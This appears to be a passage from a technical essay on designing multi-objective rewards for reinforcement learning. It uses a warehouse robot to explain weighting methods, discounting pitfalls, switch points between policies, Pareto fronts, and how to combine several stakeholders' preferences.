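A manager might well choose the deliveries first, because a robot that delivers nothing is no use to her. Suppose she then gives the safety improvement 60 points. The weights are 60/0.1 = 600 per collision and 100/100 = 1 per delivery, so K is 600 and Brisk wins. She can consistently give safety the lower score and still hold that it is extremely important, because she judged only that eliminating one collision in ten shifts is worth less than a hundred deliveries in every shift.

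When Fast drops out, the analyst has to ask the manager for new scores. The safety improvement now goes from one collision in a hundred shifts to none, which is worth 6 deliveries at 600 deliveries per collision. The speed improvement is worth 90 deliveries. To be consistent, the manager must lower her safety score from 60 to about 7, which keeps K at 600 and Brisk as the winner.

This calculation assumes that every collision is equally bad and every delivery equally good. The model that Parnell and Trainor use doesn't need this assumption because it first converts each measurement into a value, so the hundredth delivery of the day can be worth less than the first.

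### What swing weighting asks of people

Swing weighting needs fewer answers than comparing every pair of objectives, but each answer is harder to give. The manager has to imagine a robot that performs at the worst end of every range, keep both ends of each range in mind and compare a small change in risk with a large change in output. In *An improvement to swing techniques for elicitation in MCDM methods*, Danielson and Ekenberg (2019) note that decision makers often find it hard to understand how methods for obtaining weights work, and propose a refined swing technique.

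Parnell and Trainor have seen students who said they understood swing weights go back to weighting by importance alone, particularly for measures they thought they understood. Their swing weight matrix makes people judge importance and variation separately. Stakeholders place every measure in a grid with three levels of importance across the top and three levels of variation down the side, then give each cell a weight. Consistency rules require, for example, that a measure with high importance and high variation outweigh all measures in other cells. Stakeholders can also show the grid to managers who weren't in the room as a written reason for each weight.

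For the warehouse without Fast, collisions would probably go in the cell for high importance and low variation, and deliveries in the cell for medium importance and high variation. The consistency rules don't determine which of these two cells should get more weight, so someone has to decide. Parnell and Trainor acknowledge that this comparison is hard.

The work also takes time. When the US Army used the matrix to rate about a hundred installations before closing some of them, three experienced analysts with doctorates spent several hours defining the grid. For groups, Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure in which everyone spreads 100 points over the measures, people with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on an order. The group then repeats the process to agree on the numerical weights. Few reward designers are likely to do all this for a handful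 of coefficients, but if they skip it, the ranges will determine the trade-offs between measures by accident.

### Whether people adjust for the range

In multiattribute value theory, an attribute should get a greater weight when its outcomes span a wider range, other things being equal. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments to test whether people's weights change this way. The experiments compared direct ratings of importance, swing weighting and explicit trade-offs between attributes.

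Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports the results on an index where 1 means that people fully adjusted their weights to the range and 0 means that they didn't adjust them at all. Direct importance ratings scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62 and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer proposed that people take the range into account to the extent that the method makes them compare values across attributes. As a side effect, trade-off questions put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods did.

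Most other studies that Monat reviews also found that people adjusted too little. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two methods and found this with both. Monat puts the study's average at 0.34, the same as in a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler.

Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to the range in five of their six experiments. In the sixth, people rated leadership and interpersonal skills on arbitrary scales designed to be unrelated to anything they knew, and the range had a substantial effect. This suggests that answers to questionnaires about safety may be insensitive to the range, because people already have strong views about how much safety matters and so have little reason to rely on the numbers they are shown.

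Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had reached a similar explanation in 1978, after asking college students to weigh the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants. The students seemed to have plausible ranges in mind already and were unwilling to change their weights when the researchers made minor changes to the options. On this reading, the students were answering a sensible question about apartments in general, but the formula needed weights for the particular apartments on the list.

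Small risks probably make the adjustment even harder. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe studies in which people offered to pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. They argue that feelings don't scale with quantities, so people need to use calculation as well. A manager may feel much the same about one collision in a hundred shifts as about one in ten, but swing weighting requires her to value eliminating the first risk a tenth as much as eliminating the second.

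Morton and Fasolo also review an experiment in which people chose between two jobs, one with a shorter commute and one with more social contact. The job with the shorter commute was chosen by 70% of participants whose current job had a very short commute but left them isolated, compared with 33% of those whose current job was very sociable but had a long commute. People gave more weight to whichever difference felt like a loss. Swing weighting describes every change as an improvement on the worst level, so managers of a warehouse that already has a safe robot might give safety a lower weight under this method than they would if asked about the robot becoming less safe.

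### Fixing the ends of the scale

Monat thinks analysts should stop trying to make people adjust their weights for the range. In an example built to show the problem, someone chooses between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the analyst scales each attribute from 0 to 10 across these three cars, the cheapest car wins with a score of 7, even though it is no better than the others on anything except price and the most expensive costs only $200 more. With full adjustment for the range, the most expensive car wins easily. With Monat's weights and an index of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins narrowly, by 5.07 to 4.94.

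Monat proposes fixing the ends of each scale from what the decision maker has experienced or can imagine, rather than from the options on the list, and then asking simply how important each attribute is. For televisions that cost $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200, a scale fitted to the list gives the cheapest a 10 and the most expensive a 0. If the buyer considers $4,000 excellent and $6,000 terrible, and the scale runs between those prices, the same two televisions score 4.75 and 4.

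Fixed ends suit reinforcement learning because nobody has a complete list of policies before training, and finding a new one shouldn't change the penalty for a collision. But they don't make plain importance ratings reliable. Take the earlier ratings of 9 for safety and 5 for deliveries, with deliveries running from 0 to 120. If the designer sets the worst level of safety at one collision per shift, K is 216 and Brisk wins. If the designer sets it at one collision in fifty shifts, K is 10,800 and Cautious wins. The weights fit the scale only if the stakeholders had the same worst case in mind as the designer, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for other ranges.

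It seems better to fix the ends of each range first and then ask the swing question about them. Keeney did something like this in a 1992 book, where he had a client divide 100 points among improvements from each objective's minimum acceptable level to its maximum desirable level. Monat objects that using swing weights on a fixed scale takes the range into account twice, but the two steps cancel out. If safety runs from one collision per shift to none and speed from 0 to 120 deliveries, the manager who values a collision at 600 deliveries should score safety at 100 and speed at 20. Dividing by the ranges gives 100 per collision and 1/6 per delivery, so K is still 600.

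### Rewards that accumulate

So far each policy has had one figure per objective, covering a whole shift. During training, some objectives produce rewards far more often than others.

Suppose the designers want the robot to get feedback before it completes a delivery. At every step they give it a reward proportional to its speed towards its destination, scaled so that the rewards for one delivery add up to 1. A collision brings a single penalty of 1,000. K is therefore 1,000, and Brisk wins. Later an engineer upgrades the controller from one decision per second to ten without changing the reward code. A delivery now takes ten times as many steps, so its rewards add up to 10, while the collision penalty is still 1,000. K has fallen to 100, and Fast beats Brisk by 90 to 89.

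Multiplying the speed reward by the duration of a step prevents this, because the robot then earns the reward per metre instead of per decision. The same check applies to penalties. If a contact sensor triggers the collision penalty at every step while the robot leans against a shelf, the robot receives twenty penalties for a two-second contact at ten decisions per second.

### Rewards that arrive late

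At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away counts for

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13% of its size. If the robot saves time by stacking a load carelessly and drops it on someone 200 steps later, the penalty of 1,000 counts for only about 134 at the moment when the robot chooses how to stack. The discount makes no difference to the exchange rate between a delivery and a collision that happen at the same step. It works against objectives whose consequences come late, and harm often comes later than the convenience that caused it.

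The discount factor also applies per step, so the engineer's upgrade changes how quickly rewards are discounted over time. At one decision per second, 200 steps take over three minutes, but at ten per second they take 20 seconds. To keep the same discount per second, the engineer would have to raise the factor from 0.99 to about 0.999. A designer who discounts only to help training can easily overlook that the discount factor also affects how much safety counts.

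### Rewards that stop

Many tasks end when something goes wrong. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, to encourage it to finish quickly, and 100 points for a collision, which ends the episode. With 500 steps still to go and no discounting, finishing the task scores −500 and crashing at once scores about −100, so the best policy is to crash. A collision penalty well above 500 would change this, as would a bonus of more than 400 for finishing.

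The designers meant a collision to carry a penalty of 100, but it also ends the episode, which cancels all later rewards. A collision therefore lowers the return by the penalty plus the value of the rest of the episode. Here that value is negative, so a collision raises the return by about 400 with 500 steps left, leaves it unchanged with 100 left and lowers it by 50 with 50 left.

If the robot earned 1 point per step instead of losing 1, a collision would reduce its total reward by 600 points with 500 steps left but by only about 100 at the end, so it would have less and less reason to be careful as its shift went on. When each step loses a point, the incentive to crash early can be removed by letting the episode continue after a collision, with the robot out of service and still losing a point per step.

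Whether the robot scores better by ending an episode early depends on the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 500 step penalties add up to only about 99.3, so finishing beats an immediate crash by less than one point. A designer who tested the reward at this setting might conclude it was safe, then find the robot driving into walls after someone raised the discount factor to make it plan further ahead.

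### Objectives with different discount rates

All these examples use one discount factor for all objectives, but stakeholders may care about different objectives on different timescales. A delivery that arrives a month late may be nearly worthless, while an injury next month matters about as much as an injury today. If the weight on deliveries falls by 10% per day and the weight on injuries by 0.1%, then after thirty days a delivery has 4% of its original weight and an injury has 97%.

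It would be natural to give each objective its own discount factor, work out the two returns and add them with fixed weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can go wrong. An agent chooses at every step between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives the following values:

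| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

A single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can't produce the best plan either. The state in this example never changes, so the reward is one number for work and one for play. The agent should always choose the activity with the higher number, and if the numbers are equal, every plan ties, so no pair of numbers makes playing exactly once the best choice.

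The general problem shows up in a short calculation. Let V_i be the expected return on objective i from now on, and V_i′ the expected return from the next step on. Each objective satisfies V_i = r_i + γ_i V_i′, so the weighted sum is

$$\sum_i w_i V_i = \sum_i w_i r_i + \sum_i w_i \gamma_i V_i'$$

For a single reward with a single discount factor γ to do the same job, the last term would have to equal

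$$\gamma \sum_i w_i V_i'$$

If the future returns can vary independently, this requires γ_i = γ for every objective with a nonzero weight.

Pitis proves a broader version that starts from requirements on preferences instead of assuming a weighted sum. The combined preferences must follow the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and must rank two options equally whenever every individual objective does. They must also be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences held tomorrow. The method must work for any set of objectives and give each one some influence. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the first two requirements imply a weighted sum. Adding the others rules out objectives with different discount factors.

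Designers can avoid the problem by giving all objectives the same discount factor. Pitis confirms that an ordinary reward is then enough. Researchers who merge objectives have often assumed a shared discount factor without justifying it. In the warehouse, it would overvalue late deliveries, understate the seriousness of future injuries, or both.

The other solution is to let the weights change over time. After each step, Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. Once the agent has played, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. The system only has to track one extra number per objective, but its reward now depends on how much time has passed as well as on the current state and action.

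After ten steps, the weight on work is over 350 times the weight on play, although they started equal. This is because the agent's preferences at the first step now apply to every later step. Pitis doubts that this is right over long periods, since preferences change and people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes forever. One proposed compromise resets the weights periodically. In the example, the agent then plays once after each reset and works the rest of the time.

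## How the best policy changes as a weight changes

Once the designers have settled the units, ranges and discounting, the only number left to choose for the warehouse robot is K, the number of deliveries that offset one collision in the reward. In the examples so far, the best policy was Fast when K was 100, Brisk when it was 1,800 and Cautious when it was 10,000. Finding the best policy for every K shows how precise the stakeholders have to be about K.

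### Switch points

A policy's score is its deliveries minus K times its collisions. At K = 0 only deliveries count, so Fast is best. As K rises, policies with more collisions lose score faster. A switch point is a value of K at which one policy overtakes another as the best. Two policies tie when

$$K = \frac{\text{extra deliveries}}{\text{extra collisions}}$$

Fast makes 10 more deliveries per shift than Brisk and has 0.09 more collisions, so they tie at K = 10/0.09 ≈ 111. Brisk makes 30 more deliveries than Cautious and has 0.009 more collisions, so they tie at K ≈ 3,333. Cautious makes 60 more deliveries than Parked and has 0.001 more collisions, so they tie at K = 60,000.

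| K | Best policy | Collisions per shift | Deliveries per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 111 | Fast | 0.1 | 100 |
| 111 to 3,333 | Brisk | 0.01 | 90 |
| 3,333 to 60,000 | Cautious | 0.001 | 60 |
| Above 60,000 | Parked | 0 | 0 |

K can grow thirtyfold, from 111 to 3,333, without any change in the best policy. Raising it from 3,300 to 3,400, an increase of 3%, then cuts deliveries by a third and collisions by nine-tenths. A manager who doubles the weight on safety and sees no effect might conclude that the weight is broken, keep doubling it and end up with a robot that never leaves its dock. (A strict priority for safety would also choose Parked.)

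Brisk is the best policy if a collision is worth anywhere between 300 and 3,000 deliveries, so a manager who can only give that range can still choose a policy. A range of 3,000 to 4,000 is much narrower, but it doesn't settle the choice because the best policy changes within it.

Near a switch point, an algorithm that learns imperfectly could produce either policy. At K = 3,300, Brisk scores 57 and Cautious scores 56.7. The difference in reward is equivalent to 0.3 deliveries, but Brisk causes ten times as many collisions.

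*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards for language models, proves that such jumps can follow from arbitrarily small changes. The proof starts with a reward under which two actions tie for best, then adds a bonus to one of them. That action becomes the only optimal one, however small the bonus. A policy that chose the other action switches completely, and a policy that split evenly between the two now always takes the favoured action.

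The best policy can still change abruptly when there are more policies to choose from. In Minecart, the ore-digging problem with prices as weights, Abels and colleagues found that all possible weights fall into seven regions, each with its own optimal policy. In one region, fuel is so expensive that the best policy is to collect nothing. A robot that could be trained to drive at any speed might slow down smoothly as K rises, but a designer would need to check.

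An early deep learning experiment also produced an agent that did nothing. Nguyen (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, trained an agent to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which requires reversing up one side to gain speed. The agent lost a point for every time step, every forward acceleration and every backward acceleration, and each penalty had its own weight. An episode ended when the car got out or after 100 steps. With three of the six sets of weights Nguyen tried, the agent learned to leave the engine off, which avoids both acceleration penalties.

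Nguyen attributes this to setting the weight on time too low. The weight was zero in all three cases, so staying in the valley was the best policy under the reward, and more training would not have helped. Minecart is more worrying because the agent can stop working even when every objective has a positive weight.

### A policy that no weight selects

Steady doesn't appear in the table of switch points because no K makes it the best policy, although no other policy dominates it. It has 0.005 collisions and 70 deliveries per shift. It beats Cautious only when K is below 10/0.004 = 2,500, and Brisk only when K is above 20/0.005 = 4,000. It comes closest to being the best at K = 3,333, where it scores 3.3 deliveries less than either Brisk or Cautious.

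Plotting each policy as a point, with collisions on the horizontal axis and deliveries on the vertical axis, shows why. Points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope K, and a higher line means a higher score. The best policy is the last point the line touches as it slides upward, and changing K tilts the line.

A string stretched tightly over the top of the points, from Parked to Fast, touches Cautious and Brisk but passes above Steady, because at Steady's 0.005 collisions the string is at 73.3 deliveries. The last point the sliding line touches is always on the string, so no weight makes Steady the best policy. The slopes of the string's three straight segments, 60,000, 3,333 and 111, are the switch points.

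Hayes and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the set of non-dominated policies and "convex hull" for the set of policies that are best under some set of weights. Steady is on the Pareto front but not in the convex hull, so no set of weights makes it the best policy.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) drew reinforcement learning researchers' attention to this problem in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*. They introduced three test problems with known fronts and argued that a system should produce a set of policies approximating the whole front. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* states their result more exactly: a weighted sum can't find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front. A deterministic policy always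 takes the same action in the same state, and a concave region is a dent like the one that contains Steady.

Nguyen gives a small example using Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for each move. In a version with three treasures, the submarine can get 1 point of treasure in 3 moves, 26.25 in 5 or 100 in 7. The middle treasure scores at least as well as the nearest only if the weight on treasure is at least 0.079 times the weight on time, and at least as well as the farthest only if it is at most 0.027 times the weight on time, so no positive weights make the middle treasure the best choice.

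A weighted sum can miss many more policies than one. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten non-dominated policies and a concave front. They trained an agent at each of eleven settings, from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other in steps of 0.1. The weighted sum found only the two policies that fetch the nearest and the farthest treasure. Smaller steps wouldn't have found the other eight, because a weighted sum can only find the two ends of a concave front.

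### Mixing two policies

The warehouse could also run Brisk on some shifts and Cautious on the others. If it picks Brisk at random for a third of its shifts, it averages 70 deliveries and 0.004 collisions per shift. That matches Steady on deliveries and beats it on collisions, so Steady is dominated once mixtures are allowed. In the graph, mixtures of Brisk and Cautious lie on the straight line between them.

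This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training one policy for many sets of weights, cites a proof that every non-dominated policy can be recovered with some weighted sum. The proof allows policies that choose their actions at random, which leaves no dents in the front. But for the robot, the mixture is optimal only at K = 3,333, where it ties with both Brisk and Cautious. Training at that weight does not favor the mixture over either of them, so in practice a designer has to train the two policies and then mix them.

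If only long-run averages matter, mixing deterministic policies is enough to get the best result, even for preferences that no weighted sum can express. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for any way of combining objectives in which improving one objective always improves the total. The best policy mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives, so two are enough for collisions and deliveries.

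Stakeholders don't always care about averages. Suppose the warehouse has 70 parcels to ship each shift and, for simplicity, that each policy makes exactly its average number of deliveries. If unshipped parcels can wait, the mixture eventually ships them all, with fewer collisions than Steady. If they must leave the same day, the mixture ships 60 in two-thirds of the shifts and 70 in the rest, an average of 63.3, while Steady ships all 70 in every shift.

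Hayes and colleagues draw this distinction in general terms. A designer can judge the average of the results, or judge each result and then average the judgments. The two procedures agree for a weighted sum, but they can favour very different policies under other preferences. Hayes and colleagues also give cases where randomising is unacceptable in itself. Patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random, and a good average result does not justify a small chance of opening a dam's gates and flooding a town.

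So failing to select Steady is harmless when outcomes add up over many shifts and nobody minds which shift gets which policy. But it matters when every shift has to be acceptable, which is probably how most people think about safety at work.

### Sweeping the weights

A designer of a real robot usually finds where the behaviour changes by running a sweep, which means training a policy at each of many weights and measuring what it does. The sweep is needed because the designer doesn't have a table of policies from which to calculate those points.

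The spacing of the weights affects which policies a sweep finds. Suppose the weights on collisions and deliveries add up to 1 and the sweep moves them in steps of 0.1, as Shah and Jeewa did. In raw units, the first ten of the eleven settings give a K of at most 9, and all ten select Fast. The last puts all the weight on safety and selects Parked. The designer would conclude that the robot can only drive fast or stay parked. If collisions and deliveries are rescaled by their ranges over the five policies, the same eleven settings also find Brisk and Cautious, but six of them select Brisk. Multiplying K by a roughly constant factor at each step, with values such as 10, 30, 100 and 300, works better because the switch points here span almost three orders of magnitude.

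*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) uses a more efficient search called optimistic linear support. It trains at the extreme weights first, then at the weights where the policies found so far tie, since a better policy would show up most clearly there. For the robot, the extremes give Fast and Parked, which tie at K = 1,000. Training there finds Brisk, which ties with Parked at 9,000, and training at 9,000 finds Cautious. Three more runs at the remaining ties, 111, 3,333 and 60,000, find nothing better, which confirms these values as switch points. The search takes seven runs and finds every policy that a weighted sum can select.

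This count assumes that each run finds the true optimum, which deep learning doesn't guarantee. Mossalam and colleagues therefore treat their estimates of which weight to try next as a rule of thumb. They also save training time by starting each run from the network trained at the nearest earlier weight. In their tests, copying every layer except the last worked best. They reset the last layer so that the new policy wouldn't get stuck near the old one.

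The designer should record every objective separately at each weight, because a single measure can hide a failure on another objective. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (September 2026) describes experiments in which a robot with an already trained policy had to follow a requested route. A weighted sum performed best only when its weight was near 1. At large weights the success rate recovered, but only because the robot had stopped following the request and gone back to its original behaviour.

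The same experiments show that the best weight can depend on settings unrelated to stakeholders' priorities. A weight of 1 gave the best results when the steering method used a step size of 8, but success fell to 55.6% at a step size of 32. A weight of 0.1 still worked well at the largest step size but did worse at the smallest. A designer who changes the algorithm after a weight sweep should therefore repeat at least part of the sweep.

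Rare events make switch points hard to measure. In 1,000 simulated shifts, Brisk would have about 10 collisions and Cautious about 1, and chance would typically move the difference of 9 up or down by 3.3. The estimated switch point could easily fall anywhere from 2,400 to 5,300. Reporting it as 3,333 would overstate its precision, so a designer should give the range and run more shifts if the intended K lies inside it.

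### Letting stakeholders choose from a set

A sweep also produces a set of trained policies, so stakeholders can choose a policy instead of stating a weight. Hayes and colleagues recommend this when preferences are hard to put into numbers. The users of a reservoir may never agree on how many units of electricity an irrigation shortfall is worth, but a local council can look at what several policies would do and pick one. The warehouse manager would choose between a policy that makes 90 deliveries per shift and has a collision every hundred shifts, and one that makes 60 and has a collision every thousand.

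This way the people affected see the trade-off before they commit to it. Seeing the trade-off can also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic system with a single pollution objective, where a map of the results shows high pollution around a school. The planners can then add an objective for sensitive places and train again.

People who tune weights by hand tend to stop at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best one. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second combined the objectives in several ways, compared the resulting policies, and found some that were better than those in the first.

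Training requires the most computing. Nguyen's six car policies took 200,000 steps each, or 1.2 million in total. Training them in parallel made the experiment six times faster but didn't reduce the computing required. Shah and Jeewa's eleven settings took 400,000 steps each, or 4.4 million for one complete sweep. For a problem with three objectives, they used 64 settings at 800,000 steps each, or over 51 million. These 64 runs produced only 12 or 14 different policies (the paper gives both figures), because many settings produced a duplicate policy or nothing useful. A full grid in steps of 0.1 has 66 settings for three objectives and 1,001 for five.

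Some algorithms learn the whole set in one run. On the ten-policy version of Deep Sea Treasure, Shah and Jeewa also tested Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a list of non-dominated outcomes for each action instead of a single score. It found nine of the ten policies and settled after about 60,000 steps. But it stores its estimates in a table with an entry for every state and action, and the three-objective problem was already too large for this method.

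Another option is to train a single network that takes the weights as an input. Abels and colleagues did this for Minecart, so the cart could adapt to new prices without retraining. In the warehouse, such a network would let us change K without retraining, provided its behavior actually changes with K. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies of this kind, found that they can miss parts of the front. Some settled into a local optimum, and others failed to reach the best levels of objectives that rarely gave any reward.

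Whether a set of policies is complete also depends on the method that produced it. A sweep with weighted sums would leave Steady off the manager's list, and she would have no way of knowing it existed.

### Combining objectives without a weighted sum

To select a policy like Steady directly, a designer has to combine the objectives in some other way. Nguyen selected the middle treasure by capping the value of treasure at 20 before applying equal weights. The three options then score −1, 7.5 and 6.5. For the warehouse with 70 parcels per shift, capping deliveries at 70 has the same effect. Brisk and Fast get no credit for their extra speed, and Steady is best for every positive K below 2,500.

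A more general method is Chebyshev scalarisation, which measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal level and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. For the robot, the ideal is no collisions and 100 deliveries. With a weight of W on collisions and 1 on deliveries, the best policy is the one with the lowest

$$\max\big(W \times \text{collisions},\ 100 - \text{deliveries}\big)$$

At W = 5,000, the values from Parked to Fast are 100, 40, 30, 50 and 500, so Steady is best. The table shows which collision weights make each policy best under each of the three rules.

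| Rule | Fast | Brisk | Steady | Cautious | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | below 111 | 111–3,333 | never | 3,333–60,000 | above 60,000 |
| Weighted sum, deliveries capped at 70 | never | never | below 2,500 | 2,500–60,000 | above 60,000 |
| Chebyshev | below 100 | 100–3,000 | 3,000–8,000 | 8,000–100,000 | above 100,000 |

The Chebyshev weight is no longer an exchange rate between collisions and deliveries. At W = 5,000, Steady's score depends only on its shortfall in deliveries, so its collisions could rise from 0.005 to 0.006 per shift without making the score worse. A stakeholder who gave safety extreme importance would be surprised that a 20% increase in collisions does not change the reward.

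Multiplying the objectives doesn't reach every policy either. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a paper from outside reinforcement learning, raises one objective to an adjustable power and multiplies it by the other. According to the paper, the curves of equal score are then hyperbolas, which still miss some solutions. If both of the robot's objectives run from 0 for the worst of the five policies to 1 for the best, no power on safety gives Steady the highest score.

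These rules also make training harder. Most reinforcement learning algorithms split the return into what the agent has already earned and what it can still earn, and plan only for the second part. With a cap of 70 deliveries per shift, the next delivery is worth a full point after 50 deliveries and nothing after 70. The robot therefore has to track how many it has made, which gives it more situations to learn about. Hayes and colleagues warn that methods based on estimating the value of each action may still fail to find the best policy when the environment is partly random. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly using the score of a whole episode avoid the split.

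Experiments give mixed evidence on whether the Chebyshev rule is worth the extra effort. In Shah and Jeewa's sweeps, it found three of the ten Deep Sea Treasure policies, while the weighted sum found two. On the three-objective problem, it found fewer than the weighted sum. *GraphAllocBench* reports that a smoothed version handles dents in the front better than weighted sums do, but still has difficulty when the front also has gaps.

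*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) scored language models' answers on about a dozen principles, such as factuality and toxicity, and compared seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the lowest score, the median and a product. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the resulting models, the differences between the seven were indistinguishable from noise. However, the comparison used GPT-2-medium, a small and old model, and measured which answers the judge preferred overall. Two models could win equally often while making different trade-offs between factuality and toxicity, so the choice of rule may still matter to stakeholders who care about that trade-off.

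## Combining the rankings of several stakeholders

So far, one manager has decided how many deliveries a collision is worth. In practice, several people usually have a say, and they may disagree about the order of the objectives or how much more one matters than another.

### Combining orders

Suppose three managers rank the robot's objectives differently:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
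| Manager A | Safety | Speed | Energy |
| Manager B | Speed | Energy | Safety |
| Manager C | Energy | Safety | Speed |

Two of the three managers put safety above speed, two put speed above energy, and two put energy above safety. A majority vote on each pair therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Averaging their rank-based weights doesn't produce a ranking either, because every objective gets a third of the total weight.

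The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, his result covers every procedure that turns individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a group ranking. No such procedure meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
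- If everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the group ranking agrees.
- There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The group's order of two alternatives depends only on how people order those two.

Adding up rank-sum weights, which is equivalent to a voting method called the Borda count, breaks the last condition. Suppose one manager ranks safety, speed, energy and noise in that order, and two others swap safety and speed. With 4 points for first place, 3 for second and so on, speed gets 11 points and safety 10. If the first manager moves speed to the bottom of the list, speed drops to 9 points and safety wins, even though no manager has changed which of the two they rank higher. A manager who knows the formula can lower speed on purpose to make safety win.

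The theorem also matters for language models trained on human feedback, where people compare pairs of answers and a program fits a reward to their choices. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that fitting one reward to several people's comparisons aggregates their preferences. The designer therefore has to give up one of the classical conditions, and usually doesn't say which. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) states that, under the theorem, a voting rule that meets the other conditions must give one person all the authority.

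Majority voting may still work if people can disagree only in limited ways. Suppose the managers care only about collisions and deliveries, and each has an exchange rate K between the two. Given any two non-dominated policies, a manager prefers the safer one exactly when K is above the value at which the policies tie. With an odd number of managers, the majority therefore agrees with the manager whose K is in the middle, so there can't be a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related result by Duncan Black for options that lie along a line, such as porridge at different temperatures. If the managers also care about energy, each needs two exchange rates and this argument no longer works.

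Another way around Arrow's theorem is to use the strength of preferences as well as their order. Arrow left strength out deliberately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". Weights contain information about strength, so the theorem doesn't rule out combining them, but someone still has to decide how one person's "extreme" compares with another's.

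### Averaging exchange rates

Suppose an operations manager considers one collision as bad as losing 200 deliveries, while a safety officer puts the figure at 50,000. Both say that safety is extremely important. On their own, the operations manager would choose Brisk and the safety officer would choose Cautious. Three ordinary ways of averaging their views give very different results:

| What the designer averages | Combined K | Best policy |
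|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, by arithmetic mean | 25,100 | Cautious |
| Exchange rates, by geometric mean | about 3,160 | Brisk |
| Weights that add up to 1 for each person | about 400 | Brisk |

In the last row, the operations manager's weights are 0.99502 on safety and 0.00498 on deliveries, and the officer's are 0.99998 and 0.00002. The averages are 0.99750 and 0.00250, a ratio of about 400. The officer's weight on deliveries is so small that it barely affects the result.

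Each average makes an assumption about how the two people's interests compare. With d for deliveries and c for collisions, the arithmetic mean of the rates comes from adding two scores in which a delivery counts equally for both people:

$$(d - 200c) + (d - 50{,}000c) = 2\,(d - 25{,}100c)$$

If a collision counts equally for both instead, the combined rate is

$$K = \frac{2}{1/200 + 1/50{,}000} \approx 398$$

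This is almost the same as averaging the weights that add up to 1. We can't tell from the answers of 200 and 50,000 which assumption is right, because each answer describes only one person's trade-offs.

The choice of average also affects who has more influence. With the arithmetic mean of the rates, the operations manager could lower 200 to 0 and K would fall only to 25,000, but the officer could park the robot by claiming 120,000. With averaged weights, the officer can't push K much above 400 by any claim, while the operations manager can get Fast by claiming 50. With the geometric mean, the officer can change Brisk to Cautious just by claiming 56,000 instead of 50,000. An engineer who picks an average out of habit is still making a value judgement, on everyone's behalf, about how much a strong view should count against a moderate one.

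### Geometric averaging in the analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process normally combines people's pairwise comparisons with a geometric mean. Forman and Peniwati (1996) explain in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* that reversing a comparison inverts each person's score, so it should also invert the group's combined score. Arithmetic means break this rule. The two stakeholders average 25,100 deliveries per collision, but if they state their rates as collisions per delivery, the average is equivalent to only 398 deliveries per collision. The geometric mean gives about 3,160 either way. János Aczél and Thomas Saaty proved in 1983 that the geometric mean is the only average that follows this rule, returns the shared answer when everyone agrees, and doubles when everyone's answer doubles.

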